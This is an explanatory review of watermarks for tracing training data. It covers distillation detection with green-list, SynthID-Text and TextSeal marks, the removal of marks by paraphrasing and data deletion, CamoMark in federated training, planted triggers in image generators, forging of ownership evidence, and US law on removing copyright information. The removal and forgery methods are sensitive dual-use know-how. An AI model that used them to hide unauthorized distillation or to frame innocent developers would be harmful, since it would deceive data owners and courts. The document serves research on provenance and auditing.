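If 65 of 100 tokens are green and γ is one half, p is about 0.002. A trained model usually shows a much weaker bias, so the owner needs more text to detect it. If 52 of 100 tokens are green, p is 0.38, which is no evidence of a bias. If 5,200 of 10,000 are green, the share is the same but p is about 0.00003.

This sensitivity is also a weakness, since a slight bias from any other source, such as repetition, would look just as convincing. Suppose a model that was not trained on watermarked text writes 80 different tokens in different contexts, 40 of them green, and also repeats one phrase 20 times with a green token at the end. The total is 60 green out of 100, and p is 0.028. The repeated token has the same colour every time, so it provides only one observation. Counting it once gives 41 out of 81, and p rises to 0.5.

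A subtler selection bias arises when the owner shows the suspect model the watermarked text itself and scores its prediction for each next token. The key helped select the tokens in that text, so they are more often green than chance would predict. If a phrase appears twice, a model that was never trained on the text can still predict the second ending by copying the first. The copied ending will probably be green, so the model will seem to have learned the watermark. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring each sequence of preceding tokens only the first time it occurs in a document. It also counts each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once across all documents.

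Some phrases are much more common than others, so a key that happens to make many common endings green will make ordinary text look watermarked. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys on unmarked text for each watermark and kept the one whose p-values were closest to those expected by chance. They then checked the false-alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. An owner has to choose the key before testing the suspect model. An owner who instead tried 50 independent keys on that model and reported only the lowest p-value would have a 92% chance of getting one below 0.05, even if the model had never been trained on the watermarked text.

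### Detecting distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Many AI companies forbid customers from distilling their models, but it is a cheap way to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

TextSeal, a watermark that researchers at Meta published in May 2026, is a form of Gumbel-max sampling. The original method always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. Its detection test gives more weight to tokens where the model had several likely options, since those carry most of the signal.

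Sander and colleagues had a teacher model with 14 billion parameters solve 5,000 mathematics problems while writing out its reasoning. After discarding wrong or repetitive solutions, and problems that the three-billion-parameter student model could already solve, they trained the student on the remaining 2,352 solutions. They then ran the student on the same solutions and scored its most likely next token at each position. The p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without the weighting.

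The watermark didn't make the solutions less useful for training. Training on the watermarked solutions raised the student's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 64.5% to 79.9%, while a student trained on unmarked solutions reached 75.5%. This kind of watermark can reveal distillation but doesn't prevent it.

SynthID-Text and ordinary Gumbel-max sampling also left clear traces in this experiment. All the watermarks used three preceding tokens, a setting where Pan and colleagues had found no trace of SynthID-Text. The models and training differed, but the different tests probably explain much of the difference in results. Sander and colleagues showed the student the text it had been trained on, while Pan and colleagues had it write about unrelated subjects, where many of the three-token sequences had never occurred in its training data.

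Their test is therefore harder to use. The owner needs the training text and the student's prediction at every position in it. A company that stores its model's answers may have the text, although it wouldn't know which answers the student's developer kept. A chat service that returns only finished answers may not provide the predictions.

### Paraphrasing before training

A developer who can't delete the marked text can still rewrite it. Pan and colleagues compared ordinary paraphrasing with a targeted kind that estimates which tokens the watermark favours and avoids them. They also tried leaving the training text unchanged and correcting for the estimated bias when the student model generates text. In the paper's summary diagram, removal raises the p-value from 9 × 10⁻²³ to 0.3, but the detailed results depend on the method and the watermark.

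| Watermark and preceding tokens | Tokens tested | No removal | Ordinary paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, none | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, one | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, two | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
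| SynthID-Text, one | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Ordinary paraphrasing left the two strongest green-list marks easy to detect. It does more damage to marks that depend on more preceding tokens, because changing one token also spoils the evidence from the tokens after it. If a paraphraser kept each token with an independent probability of 0.8, a mark that uses no preceding tokens would keep 80% of its evidence. A mark that uses two would keep only 0.8³, or 51%, because each token's evidence survives only if that token and the two before it are all kept.

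Targeted paraphrasing removed every mark but also most of the student's gains from training. On MT-Bench, which grades written answers out of 10, the student scored 2.64 before training and between 3.86 and 4.24 after training on the original answers. After training on targeted paraphrases, it scored between 2.01 and 3.04, sometimes lower than before training. After training on ordinary paraphrases, it scored between 2.90 and 3.40.

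Correcting the student's output kept nearly all of the gain, with scores between 3.67 and 4.16. Pan and colleagues say that this method, too, removes the watermark thoroughly, but their figures for the green list suggest otherwise. When the list did not depend on preceding tokens, the p-value fell from 0.082 at 1,000 tokens to 0.027 at 2,000 and 0.012 at 3,000, so an owner who collected more text would probably find the mark.

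Training on answers from several teachers can weaken the marks without any rewriting. When half of the answers came from a teacher with a green-list watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-values for the two marks were 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.003, compared with 4 × 10⁻²⁸ and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ with a single teacher. Part of the increase must come from halving the number of answers that carried each mark.

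### A mark carried by meaning

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on a different kind of mark. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert a made-up association ("trigger = target") into 10% of a teacher model's written reasoning. The teacher's owner later asks the suspect model about the trigger and checks whether it answers with the target. Using 20 questions, the researchers detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for each of the three student models they tested, and had a false alarm rate of at most 2%.

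Ma and colleagues then paraphrased the reasoning before training, and the mark became easier to detect. They suggest that paraphrasing reinforced the association, though they didn't test this explanation. It is plausible because paraphrasing is meant to preserve a sentence's meaning, and this mark is part of the meaning. A student model trained on the same association in more varied wording may also learn it more generally. A green-list mark, by contrast, depends on the exact choice and order of tokens, which paraphrasing isn't meant to preserve. The two studies used different paraphrasing programs, so the type of mark may not fully explain the difference in their results.

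The association also survived a filter that deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and a distillation method meant to remove statistical watermarks. All of these treatments made the student models worse at mathematics. Ma and colleagues conclude that any treatment strong enough to weaken the mark would also destroy the reasoning that made distillation worthwhile.

That goes beyond their evidence, because none of the three treatments tried to find and delete the marked tenth of the data. This watermark is pattern-based, and the marked examples all contribute to one odd answer. A developer who came across that answer could try to trace it back to the marked examples, as in the Qwen3-8B experiment on planted science answers. A mark carried by the meaning of a few examples is easier to remove by deleting data than one spread over every token, but harder to remove by rewriting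 the text.

A mark can also reach a student that never sees the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies students that write their own answers and learn from another model's scores. The scoring model secretly adds 5% of the scale to a good answer that shows a chosen habit, such as one style of quotation mark or one way of solving a geometry problem, and subtracts 5% if the answer shows the alternative. Two answers whose ordinary scores differ by more than 10% of the scale therefore stay in the same order.

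When the mark used one habit at a time, the preferred alternative became 6 to 65 percentage points more common in the students' correct answers. To test a suspect model, the owner compares it with a pool of models that never received the marked scores. In the two settings where the researchers tried it, this test flagged all eight marked models and none of 40 unmarked models from other families. Paraphrasing the training text wouldn't remove the mark, because the student wrote the text and the mark is in the scores.

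### Filtering contributions during training

In federated training, the server has no access to the participants' examples, so it can't delete suspicious ones, but it can discard model updates that differ too much from the rest. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) tests whether text watermarks survive this filtering.

In the experiments, 30 participants, two of whom had watermarked text, trained models with 410 million to one billion parameters. When the server averaged the updates, three of the four watermarks left clear traces, with p-values as low as 10⁻⁵⁹. When it used RandEigen, a strong filter for unusual updates, no watermark gave a p-value below 0.05. The filter rejected marked updates partly because their text came from a language model, while the other participants used human writing.

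The researchers' method, CamoMark, makes a marked update resemble an ordinary one. The participant keeps the watermarked text but adjusts its numerical representation inside the model until its gradient roughly matches that of unmarked text. The changes are small, but they add up over many rounds of training. The owners could detect the mark in all six combinations of model and dataset, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.046.

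They next tried nine ways of removing the mark from the finished models, using further training, pruning and distillation. Testing with one participant's text, which made up 3.3% of the training data, still detected the mark in 33 of the 54 cases. Testing with both participants' text, 6.6% of the data, detected it in all 54.

Huang and colleagues describe the mark as robust to most treatments even at 3.3%, which is correct but generous, since many of the successes were only just below 0.05. The improvement at 6.6% came from combining the participants' evidence, which required them to share their keys. They hadn't marked more data, since there were two participants in both cases. CamoMark also requires participants to compute their own updates, so someone who only publishes a dataset couldn't use it.

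### Learning speed in image generators

Owners of image collections can mark pairs of pictures and captions so that a generator fine-tuned on them produces a planted result when a prompt contains a trigger. *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that generators learn such marked examples faster than ordinary ones, and that this difference appears in the model's internal features during fine-tuning.

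Learning speed can therefore serve as a kind of importance score. A simple version would be

speed(z) = loss on z before fine-tuning − loss on z after a few rounds

although the study compared internal features and not losses. The marked examples should come near the top of this ranking, and no clean validation set is needed. The likely reason is the one behind the low-loss penalty described earlier, that planted examples all teach the same link. If 500 captions contain the trigger, the model practises that link 500 times in each pass through the data, but may see an unusual building only once.

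By this reasoning, a trainer who deleted the examples learned fastest would lose some good ones, since near-duplicates and very simple pictures may be quick to learn too. The trainer might also miss unrelated pictures with individual captions, which would have no shared link to speed up learning.

The researchers used learning speed to identify the marked examples, then found the trigger words in the captions and edited the generator to stop it responding to them. Afterwards, the owner's test failed, and the generator still worked well on ordinary prompts.

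*Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (CVPR Findings 2026) tested faint watermarks in training images that are meant to reappear in the output of a generator fine-tuned on them. The watermarks usually did reappear, and they survived some common image processing. They held up less well under realistic threats, and a removal method introduced in the paper eliminated them without harming the fine-tuning. If every image is watermarked, a trainer has no unmarked images for comparing learning speeds, and so has to clean the images rather than choose which to delete.

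### Watermarks in deployed language models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Stanciuc (2026) reported that month, in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, that Anthropic had signed the accompanying code of practice and begun marking the output of its Claude models worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, new models watermark all the text they generate, and so do many earlier ones. Images and some other files carry signed metadata instead.

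The text watermark works much like those described above. Anthropic, quoted in Search Engine Journal, says it uses "the key and a few words that come before" to determine the next word. Li and colleagues describe the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text.

Anthropic warns that a detected mark does not conclusively prove where a text came from. Claude may only have proofread, translated or summarised a person's writing, and somebody may have changed the text afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a company's staff drafted and Claude tidied up. The absence of a mark also proves little, because heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove a mark, and a short passage may contain too few words for a reliable result. Only certain organisations can use the detector so far, including regulators,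 news media and independent researchers.

Anthropic says it marks text for transparency and to comply with the law, and doesn't mention detecting models trained on Claude's output. The watermark might still leave a trace in such models. Pan and colleagues' results for SynthID-Text suggest that this would depend heavily on how many preceding words the watermark uses, and "a few" could mean a number at which they found no trace of the watermark in a student model's own writing.

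If the watermark does leave a trace, the trace will become harder to interpret as marked text spreads. A developer who collects ordinary web pages will also collect press releases, translations and essays produced with Claude. A model trained on enough of them could pick up the watermark even if its developer never used Claude to produce training data.

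## Judging an ownership claim, including when the mark is missing

A developer could be wrongly accused of copying because a test correctly detected a watermark that their model had picked up from ordinary web pages. An ownership claim combines four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a verification test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is present | The planted response appears far more often than in unmarked models | Nearly everything |
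| The developer trained the model on this data | Proof that the mark is older than the model, and that models trained on other data don't respond to it | Part of the case |
| The claimant owns the data | Dated originals, contracts, records of who collected and labelled it | Very little |
| The use was unlawful | The licence terms and the law that applies | Nothing |

Even a reliable test may show less about training than an owner wants. Shao and colleagues count a model as trained on a dataset if it was "partly" trained on it. A developer's model could therefore test positive after training on a few marked pictures that somebody else had copied into another collection.

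Evidence that a model was trained on a dataset doesn't establish who owns the dataset. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) points out that radioactive data was meant for tracing data, not for proving ownership. Conventional watermarks inside the files can serve as proofs of ownership, but *Data Taggants* (2024) notes that they aren't designed to survive use of the data. Even that proof is open to dispute, because a new watermark can overwrite an old one. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) says that whoever marks an image last can plausibly claim to be its author. Similarly, a thief could add a new pattern to a copied dataset and republish it, and models trained on the copy would respond to the thief's pattern.

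### Making an innocent model look guilty

A forger needs no influence over training. In *DATABench*, the innocent model was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained on unmarked images, and the forger had 7,500 other images to pass off as the model's training data. Without changing the model, the forger searched for small changes to those images that would make it produce the outputs the test requires. The changes push the model towards a planted label if the test checks for one, or raise its confidence in the correct label if the test checks for unusual confidence.

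Shao and colleagues tried five ways of finding such changes. One, projected gradient descent (PGD), refines each image in many small steps. The table shows how often the innocent model gave the supposedly planted response.

| Mark | No forgery | PGD with access to the model's internals | PGD without that access | Best of the five without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW | 10.0% | 98.4% | 18.5% | 35.1% |
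| UBW | 11.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 38.0% |
| ZeroMark | 10.0% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Domain watermark | 11.7% | 89.4% | 19.5% | 35.2% |

PGD without access to the model's internals raised DVBW's success rate to only 18.5%, but the p-value was still 0.00 to two decimal places, which rules out chance but not forgery. Because 18.5% is below the 25% limit, the benchmark's two criteria led to opposite conclusions about the same model.

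The original DVBW test should have prevented this false alarm, since a success rate below 25% can't pass it with a margin of 20 points. The forgery experiments may have used a smaller margin, or the altered images may often have made the chosen label more probable without making it the top answer. The success rate alone can't have determined the result, because the test gave opposite results at almost the same rate. After the autoencoder treatment, a model that had trained on marked data had a success rate of 16.4% and a p-value of 1.00, so the test missed it. A forgery had a success rate of 16.9% and a p-value of 0.00, so the test flagged a model that hadn't trained on marked data.

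Requiring both a low p-value and a success rate of at least 25% would have stopped three of the five DVBW forgeries made without access to the internals. A limit of 40% would have stopped all such forgeries for all four marks. Untreated marks on CIFAR-10 had success rates between 67% and 100%, so they would still have passed. But the 40% limit would also reject a valid claim against a trainer who had weakened a mark to 30%. An owner can still base a claim on a weakened mark by comparing its success rate with chance, as described earlier, but only if other evidence rules out forgery.

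Methods that test for familiarity with the owner's data instead of a planted mark can also wrongly flag models that didn't train on it, sometimes even when nobody has forged evidence. Two such methods produced false alarms on the innocent model by the benchmark's own thresholds. A classic membership inference attack gave it an average score of 0.54, where anything above 0.5 points to training, compared with 0.62 for a model that had trained on the data. Dataset Inference gave the innocent model a p-value of 0.01.

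With another method, Data-use Auditing, forged evidence looked stronger than real evidence. The owner makes two slightly different versions of each example, publishes one and keeps the other secret, then checks whether the model is more confident on the published versions. For a model that had trained on the data, the test needed 16.7% of the examples to reach a verdict. For the innocent model, which had not, it reached no verdict even with all the examples. After forgery, it needed as little as 0.13%, with or without access to the model's internals. An auditor should be suspicious of a result so much stronger than real training on the data produces.

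### Why ZeroMark was harder to forge

ZeroMark uses a measurement that the forger's images don't control. It starts with ordinary images and moves each one to the model's decision boundary, where a slight change switches the answer. It then estimates the boundary gradient, the direction in which the answer changes fastest, and compares it with the owner's secret pattern. The two tend to line up if the model has learned the pattern, and should be nearly perpendicular if it hasn't. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions in a space that large is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018.

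With access to the innocent model's internals, PGD made it give the planted answer for 98.4% of the forged images, but ZeroMark's p-value stayed at 1.00. The forged images relied on weaknesses the model already had, which had little to do with the direction of its gradients around ordinary images. Of the ten forgeries made with or without access, only one passed the test, with a p-value of 0.01.

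Shao and colleagues conclude that more complex auditing processes are harder to forge, but their results may depend less on complexity than on what the forger was aiming for. When the forger had access to the model's internals, the forged images had almost identical success rates for ZeroMark and DVBW, which suggests that they were made similarly and didn't target the gradients. A forger with that access could first measure the model's boundary gradients and then claim a matching pattern as the secret mark. ZeroMark would probably need protection against that too. It is also easy to evade, since slight noise in the model's outputs made the test fail.

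### Fixing the evidence beforehand

All of these forgeries require access to the model before the forger presents the evidence. An owner can answer a suspicion of forgery by registering the mark before releasing the data, for example with the sealed cryptographic record that Adi and colleagues proposed. The record should cover the pattern, the chosen label, the marked examples and the test the owner will run. Li and colleagues, in their survey of dataset ownership, also mention blockchains, which are shared ledgers that are hard to alter. Such a record proves when somebody registered the mark, but not that they created the data, since a thief can register stolen data too.

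Registration doesn't help if innocent models respond to the mark anyway, as the one in the *X-Mark* study did to some extent. Choosing the label at random limits this risk, though less than a p-value may suggest. If an innocent model labels any image with a certain cross "ship", an owner who picks the label at random from ten classes has a one in ten chance of picking "ship" too. Testing a thousand more images with the same cross doesn't reduce that chance, because they all share one pattern and one label. Using four unrelated patterns, each with its own random label, would reduce the chance of a complete match to one in 10,000.

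Control models show how often innocent models fail the test in practice. They should do the same task as the suspect model, have a similar design and come from similar data, but without the marks. A handful isn't enough. If none of k independent control models fails, the false-alarm rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

With 20 control models, that is 14%, and an owner needs 59 to bring it below 5%. An owner who trains that many has a much stronger basis for a claim than one who quotes a p-value from testing one suspect model on 100 images.

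A judge can make forgery harder still by choosing the test images and having the owner add the registered pattern to them. The forger then can't use PGD to tailor a separate change to each image. Another of the attacks finds a single change that works on many images. It made the innocent model give DVBW's planted answer 65.6% of the time when the forger had access to the model's internals, and 35.1% of the time without that access. Registration would stop this attack if the forger had no access to the suspect model, or a similar one, before registering.

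None of these safeguards protects a developer who unknowingly collected marked examples from a public source. Somebody could deliberately post marked pictures online and then accuse whoever trained on them. The mark, the date and the training would all be genuine, but the claimant might own nothing except the marked pictures.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Some marks fail even when nobody attacks them. This happened to two of the five marking methods in the ImageNet experiment described earlier, where Shao and colleagues used a transformer as the suspect model. The domain watermark had a success rate of 0%. UBW-C had a success rate of 20% and a p-value of 1.00. UBW-C counts any wrong answer as a success, and the model was wrong on 26.6% of ordinary photographs, so the mark seems to have had no effect.

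Both methods had worked on CIFAR-10. They use clean-label marks that the owner designs with the help of a neural network. The benchmark assumes this network is a standard ResNet-18, so on ImageNet its architecture didn't match the suspect model's. That mismatch is a plausible cause, though the images and the number of classes also changed. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the version of the radioactive data test that uses the model's internals is weak when there are few classes or few examples in each.

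How much a failed test should count depends on how often the mark survives in models that did train on the data. Let s be that rate, f the rate at which innocent models pass the test, and q the probability of training before the test. After a failed test, the probability becomes

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The figures in the next table are invented and start from even odds.

| Situation | s | f | Probability of training if the test succeeds | If it fails |
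|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Trainers usually remove marks | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Forgers are active | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

In the second row, a failed test hardly changes the odds, because most trainers who used the data would have removed the mark. In the third row, a successful test is very weak evidence, because half of the models that weren't trained on the data also pass.

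### Finding out that somebody removed a mark

An owner whose test fails may still suspect that the trainer deleted the marked examples. Conclusions about proving this come from reasoning about how the scores work, not from experiments.

An auditor can learn the most by comparing the released dataset with the data the developer trained on, which a court might order the developer to hand over. Suppose an owner released 50,000 images, 5,000 of them marked, and the developer used 45,000. If the developer had dropped 5,000 images at random, about 500 of the missing images would be marked, with a standard deviation of about 20. If 4,000 of the missing images are marked, chance can't explain it. The auditor would have to search for near-copies as well as identical files, because developers often shrink or compress images before training.

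An auditor who has both datasets can prove from the 45,000 remaining images that the developer used the data, so the watermark is no longer needed. The deletions matter mainly as evidence of intent, and they may be innocent, since anyone cleaning a dataset would want to remove a frog labelled "dog".

Scoring the released examples again could help the auditor tell cleaning from concealment. Deleting nearly everything below a certain score, marked or not, looks like ordinary cleaning. But if the developer deleted the marked images and kept unmarked ones with equally low scores, they were probably looking for the marks. Missing clean-label marks would be especially strong evidence of concealment, because a routine search for wrong labels would not normally remove them.

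The auditor's scores may differ from the developer's because they depend on the features, the validation images and the choice of K. The developer's records, if they still exist, would show which of these the developer used, and a proof like the one in ZK-Value could confirm the calculation. A dishonest developer might also put the marked examples back before handing over the dataset. The auditor can check for this by retraining on the dataset. If the retrained model responds to the mark and the suspect model doesn't, either the developer used a different dataset or changed the training or the model in some other way.

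An auditor who has only the finished model can't use importance scores to detect the deletion. Calculating gradient-based scores requires the training examples as well as the model. An owner can calculate KNN-Shapley scores for the released dataset, but those scores would be the same whatever the developer had deleted.

The owner can still check whether the model seems to have been trained on their unmarked images but doesn't respond to the mark. If so, the developer may have deleted the marked examples, or treated the images or the model to remove the mark. The mark may also never have worked. To check this, the owner could train several similar models on the released data. If they all learned the mark, removal of some kind would be the likelier explanation. The weak point is the test for whether the model was trained on the unmarked images, because of the false alarms described above. Data-use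 Auditing may work better if the owner randomly chooses which version of each example to publish and registers those choices beforehand. The signal is then spread across the whole dataset, so it would survive the deletion of a tenth of the examples.

### The ban on removing copyright information

In the US, Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter" copyright management information without permission, which might seem to cover deleting a watermark. Vanderbilt Law School's *Meta Faces Copyright Claims* gives a work's title and its author's name as examples of this information, and Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, adds licences and terms of use.

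Removal breaks this law only if it is intentional and the person knows, or has reason to know, that it will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". A trainer who deletes marks to pass a verification test is plainly trying to conceal something, but whether what they are concealing is an infringement depends on whether the training was lawful.

That question decided the claim in Kadrey v. Meta, in which authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. They argued that Meta had removed copyright information from the books to hide what it was doing. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let this claim go ahead. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria allows Kadrey plaintiffs to proceed against Meta* (2025) notes that courts had disagreed about whether such a removal injures someone enough to give them the right to sue. Chhabria sided with a New York judge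 who had ruled in a case against OpenAI that it does.

The claim failed three months later because Chhabria had by then ruled that Meta's copying was fair use, which US law doesn't treat as infringement. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) therefore holds that removing the information could not have helped or hidden an infringement. Chhabria added that Congress could hardly have meant to excuse fair users from liability for copying but make them liable for removing "some boilerplate" in the process. A New Jersey court had decided the opposite in 2015, partly because the law doesn't expressly require that an infringement result, but Chhabria rejected that reasoning.

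A footnote in the order discusses an issue similar to watermark removal. The authors' one surviving theory was that Meta had made Llama less likely to reproduce copyright notices, and so less likely to reveal that the model was trained on protected books. A trainer who deletes marked examples has much the same aim. Chhabria didn't have to decide whether hiding evidence of training could count as concealment, because there was no infringement to conceal.

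The result could be different where training isn't fair use. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that the fair-use ruling rested on the evidence in that case. Judge Chhabria wrote that the authors who sued might well have won if they had shown that AI-generated works would dilute the market for their books.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since narrowed the ban in another way. A group of programmers complained that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, sometimes reproduced their code without the attribution their licences required. In September 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of this claim. In the court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) reasons that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. In *Victory!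 Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

The programmers also argued that the companies had removed information from the code before training on it, which is closer to removing a watermark. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier, so the question remains open in the Ninth Circuit.

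### Suits still in progress

Music publishers have made a removal claim against Anthropic in Concord v. Anthropic, a case about song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic told the court a day after the GitHub decision that the decision supported dismissing this claim. The publishers had asked the judge, Eumi Lee, to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed the copyright in 499 lyrics and that its copying was not fair use. As of mid-October 2026, Lee had not ruled on the removal claim or fair use.

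The outcome is hard to predict from reports of the hearings. At one, Lee seemed open to the fair-use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A California judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

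Other copyright owners have accused Anthropic of removing information. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* describes a claim for nearly $50 million by the owners of 274 songs that Presley recorded. A music company has made a similar accusation, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. A 3D artist filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta had removed copyright information from art used for training. The judge dismissed the case but let the artist amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

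The British case Getty Images v. Stability AI involved visible watermarks. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training. In November 2025 the High Court in London found limited trade mark infringement because early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks in their output.

### How the law might treat a hidden mark

None of these rulings concerns a hidden training-data watermark, so we can only infer how a US court would treat one. A cross stamped on an image of a frog doesn't name an author or state a licence. But the law also covers identifying numbers and symbols that refer to such information, and an owner who had registered the cross might argue that it is such a symbol. That argument would be harder for a planted response, which exists only in a trained model's behaviour.

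Whether the ban applies could also depend on how the trainer removes the mark. An autoencoder that strips the pattern from a photograph alters a copy of an existing work, which fits the wording of the ban fairly well. A trainer who uses importance scores deletes the marked photograph and leaves the others unchanged. The owner would then have to argue that the mark belonged to the dataset as a whole, and that the trainer had removed it from a copy of that larger work.

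An owner whose data came with a licence may do better to sue for breach of contract, because that claim doesn't depend on whether the mark counts as copyright information. The owner must still show that the developer accepted the licence and used the data. The programmers in the GitHub case still have two contract claims, which the appeal didn't cover.
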